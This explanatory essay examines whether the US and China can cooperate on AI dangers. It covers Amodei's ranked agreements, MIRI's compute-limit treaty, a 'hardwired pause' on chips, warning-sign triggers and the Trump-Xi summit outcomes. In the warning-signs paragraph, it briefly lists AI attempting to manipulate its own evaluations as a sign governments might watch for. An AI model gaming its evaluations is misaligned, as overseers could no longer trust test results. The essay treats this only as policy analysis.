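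The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* gives a reason for doubt from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies have less computing power, so AI that improves itself beyond human control seems far off to them. Beijing worries more that people could use AI to organise a movement against the Communist Party. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, thought that the two presidents could create room for a slowdown without agreeing on rules, by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries.

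### Amodei's four agreements

Dario Amodei, who called for slower AI development that month, had been a sceptic himself. In an earlier essay he described stopping or even substantially slowing AI as untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going and he could not see how to persuade them otherwise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made coordination with those countries the last of three steps, to attempt "to the extent this is possible". According to the Los Angeles Times, he ranked the possible agreements from easiest to hardest:

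1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release for risks such as cyber-attacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself.
4. Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

Amodei thought a speed limit on AI progress would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. A government that makes a smaller concession loses less if the other side cheats, so it needs less trust before it agrees. But a smaller concession may also bring less safety. Amodei's argument works only if much of the danger comes from the fastest progress.

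Amodei also wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* quotes his aim of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible", and reports that China's *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. China has little reason to accept a joint slowdown designed to keep it behind. This part of the essay may have hurt the chances of an agreement more than any doubt he expressed about reaching one.

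In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would be much weaker if inspectors could confirm that those states had also paused. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would remain. Reliable inspections might therefore convince him that a pause is feasible without making him want one.

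### Three designs

Other people responded to doubts about treaties by drafting one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), published by MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could continue safely, but people could keep using existing AI.

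The limit would be a maximum number of arithmetic operations per training run, and governments would enforce it by tracking AI chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. (The speed is only illustrative.) A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the American bill to ban superintelligence, would then need about 2,900 chips for 100 days:

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 2,900

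An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns can therefore calculate the most computation it could have used for training. The limit becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁶. This may be why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training.

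In October 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers published a report on a "hardwired pause", which would restrict AI chips. Three of the group's members, professors at Berkeley, explained the idea in an article in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models but could still make chips that only run approved ones, for example by building a model's weights into the hardware. Governments would phase out older chips as the new ones became available. Businesses could still use AI during the pause, which the professors think could last a decade or more.

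Such a pause might be enforceable because few companies can supply what chip makers need. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company for its mirrors. Anyone breaking the pause would also need to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond current ones, while convincing the world that the chips were doing other work.

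The professors expect a government to hold back if it remembers that it will deal with the same rival again. Suppose cheating brings a single gain worth 3, after which the agreement collapses and the cheat loses 1 every year. (The numbers are invented.) If a government values each year at 80 per cent of the one before, those future losses are worth

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

and it does better to comply. If it values each year at 70 per cent of the one before, they are worth only about 2.3, and it cheats. The professors acknowledge that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience. The argument also fails if a government expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, because it would not then fear retaliation. Other difficulties are that governments would need a thorough count of existing chips, and that the owners of approved models could become protected monopolists.

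Wagman proposed that governments restrict AI development only when agreed warning signs appeared. These could include AI doing more of its own research, increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate its evaluations, and unusual growth in a developer's use of computing power. The two governments would have to agree only about a few catastrophes that neither wants, not about censorship or military power. But many of the signs would be visible only inside a laboratory, and China is reluctant to let outsiders in. The hardwired pause could be inspected at chip factories without access to anybody's model, but it would place a far greater burden on the companies that make and buy chips.

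Brundage and Werner (2025) also argued, in *America First Meets Safety First*, that Trump could secure his legacy by striking an AI deal with China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions *AI 2040: Plan A*, another plan for an international effort, which the group had published shortly before. Widespread pessimism evidently did not stop people from working on treaties, though it may have reduced how many did so or how much funding they received.

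A detailed treaty design may also matter less than its drafters hope. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal, and neither took effect. The nuclear powers later agreed to narrower measures one at a time, starting with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The American and Chinese governments may likewise reveal what they would accept on AI only when they bargain. Until then, claims that one of them would never agree are premature.

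### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the results, citing a White House fact sheet. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a communication channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

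On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. An exchange of testing methods is a small step towards the second agreement on Amodei's list, but it would not oblige anyone to test a model or withhold one that failed.

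Trump and Xi met again the following week at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this, so the public has only an American official's account. Neither government can point to a text if it suspects the other of breaking the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supported the principle but said that people still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

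None of these measures limits AI development, so no company has to train a smaller model or delay a release because of them. VOA also quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he said at the Shenzhen summit that "we have to be careful" with it. The Brussels Times argues that China has its own reasons to continue, because it is catching up with American models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States.

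### Whether pessimism held the governments back

The two presidents agreed to talk about AI even though experts had predicted failure less than two weeks before the summit, so public pessimism does not always stop governments from trying. Bessent's remark about illusions even suggests that low expectations can help, because a politician who expresses doubts about a rival can negotiate without looking naive.

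A weaker claim could still be true, that pessimism makes governments aim lower. They agreed to something close to what the sceptics thought possible. Chatham House had allowed for limited coordination in narrow areas. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article written after the summit, describes communication about incidents as the most feasible kind of cooperation. Officials may have chosen modest goals because experts had told them that larger ones were hopeless, but the experts may equally have been describing what officials already wanted. Forlini's article cited the leaders' apparent lack of interest, so the predictions partly reflected the governments' positions and can't fully explain them.

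The reasons politicians gave in public support this second explanation, because they concerned rivalry between the US and China rather than what experts had said about diplomacy. The Week reports that Trump thought regulation would help China, and that Chinese leaders regarded talk of safety rules as an attempt to slow their country down. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wrote that Beijing would be happy to watch Washington frighten America into slowing itself down.

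No official appears to have cited expert pessimism as a reason not to try. The nearest examples are Baroness Neville-Jones and Lord Tarassenko, who doubted in the House of Lords that a moratorium could work. Both gave their own judgement, and Neville-Jones made clear that she would have liked one. But an official who dropped the idea after reading a pessimistic report would probably not mention it in a speech, so internal advice and budget decisions would be better places to look.

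There is little evidence about whether experts hide their support for a treaty. Campaigners for a halt to AI development have accused others concerned about AI safety of privately wanting a halt but keeping quiet to protect their influence. They say some people defend this silence as playing an "inside game". The accusation describes preference falsification, but the campaigners making it want more allies and do not identify the people they talked to.

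No published poll appears to ask the same people both whether they want an AI treaty and whether they think one is possible. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll comes closest. At least 31 per cent of its respondents wanted to ban or delay superhuman AI but expected someone to develop it anyway. They might have expected this because they thought governments would fail to agree or would never try.

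Separate polls on the two questions would not show how many people wanted a treaty but thought it impossible. If 60 per cent wanted one and 30 per cent thought one possible, the share holding both views could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent.
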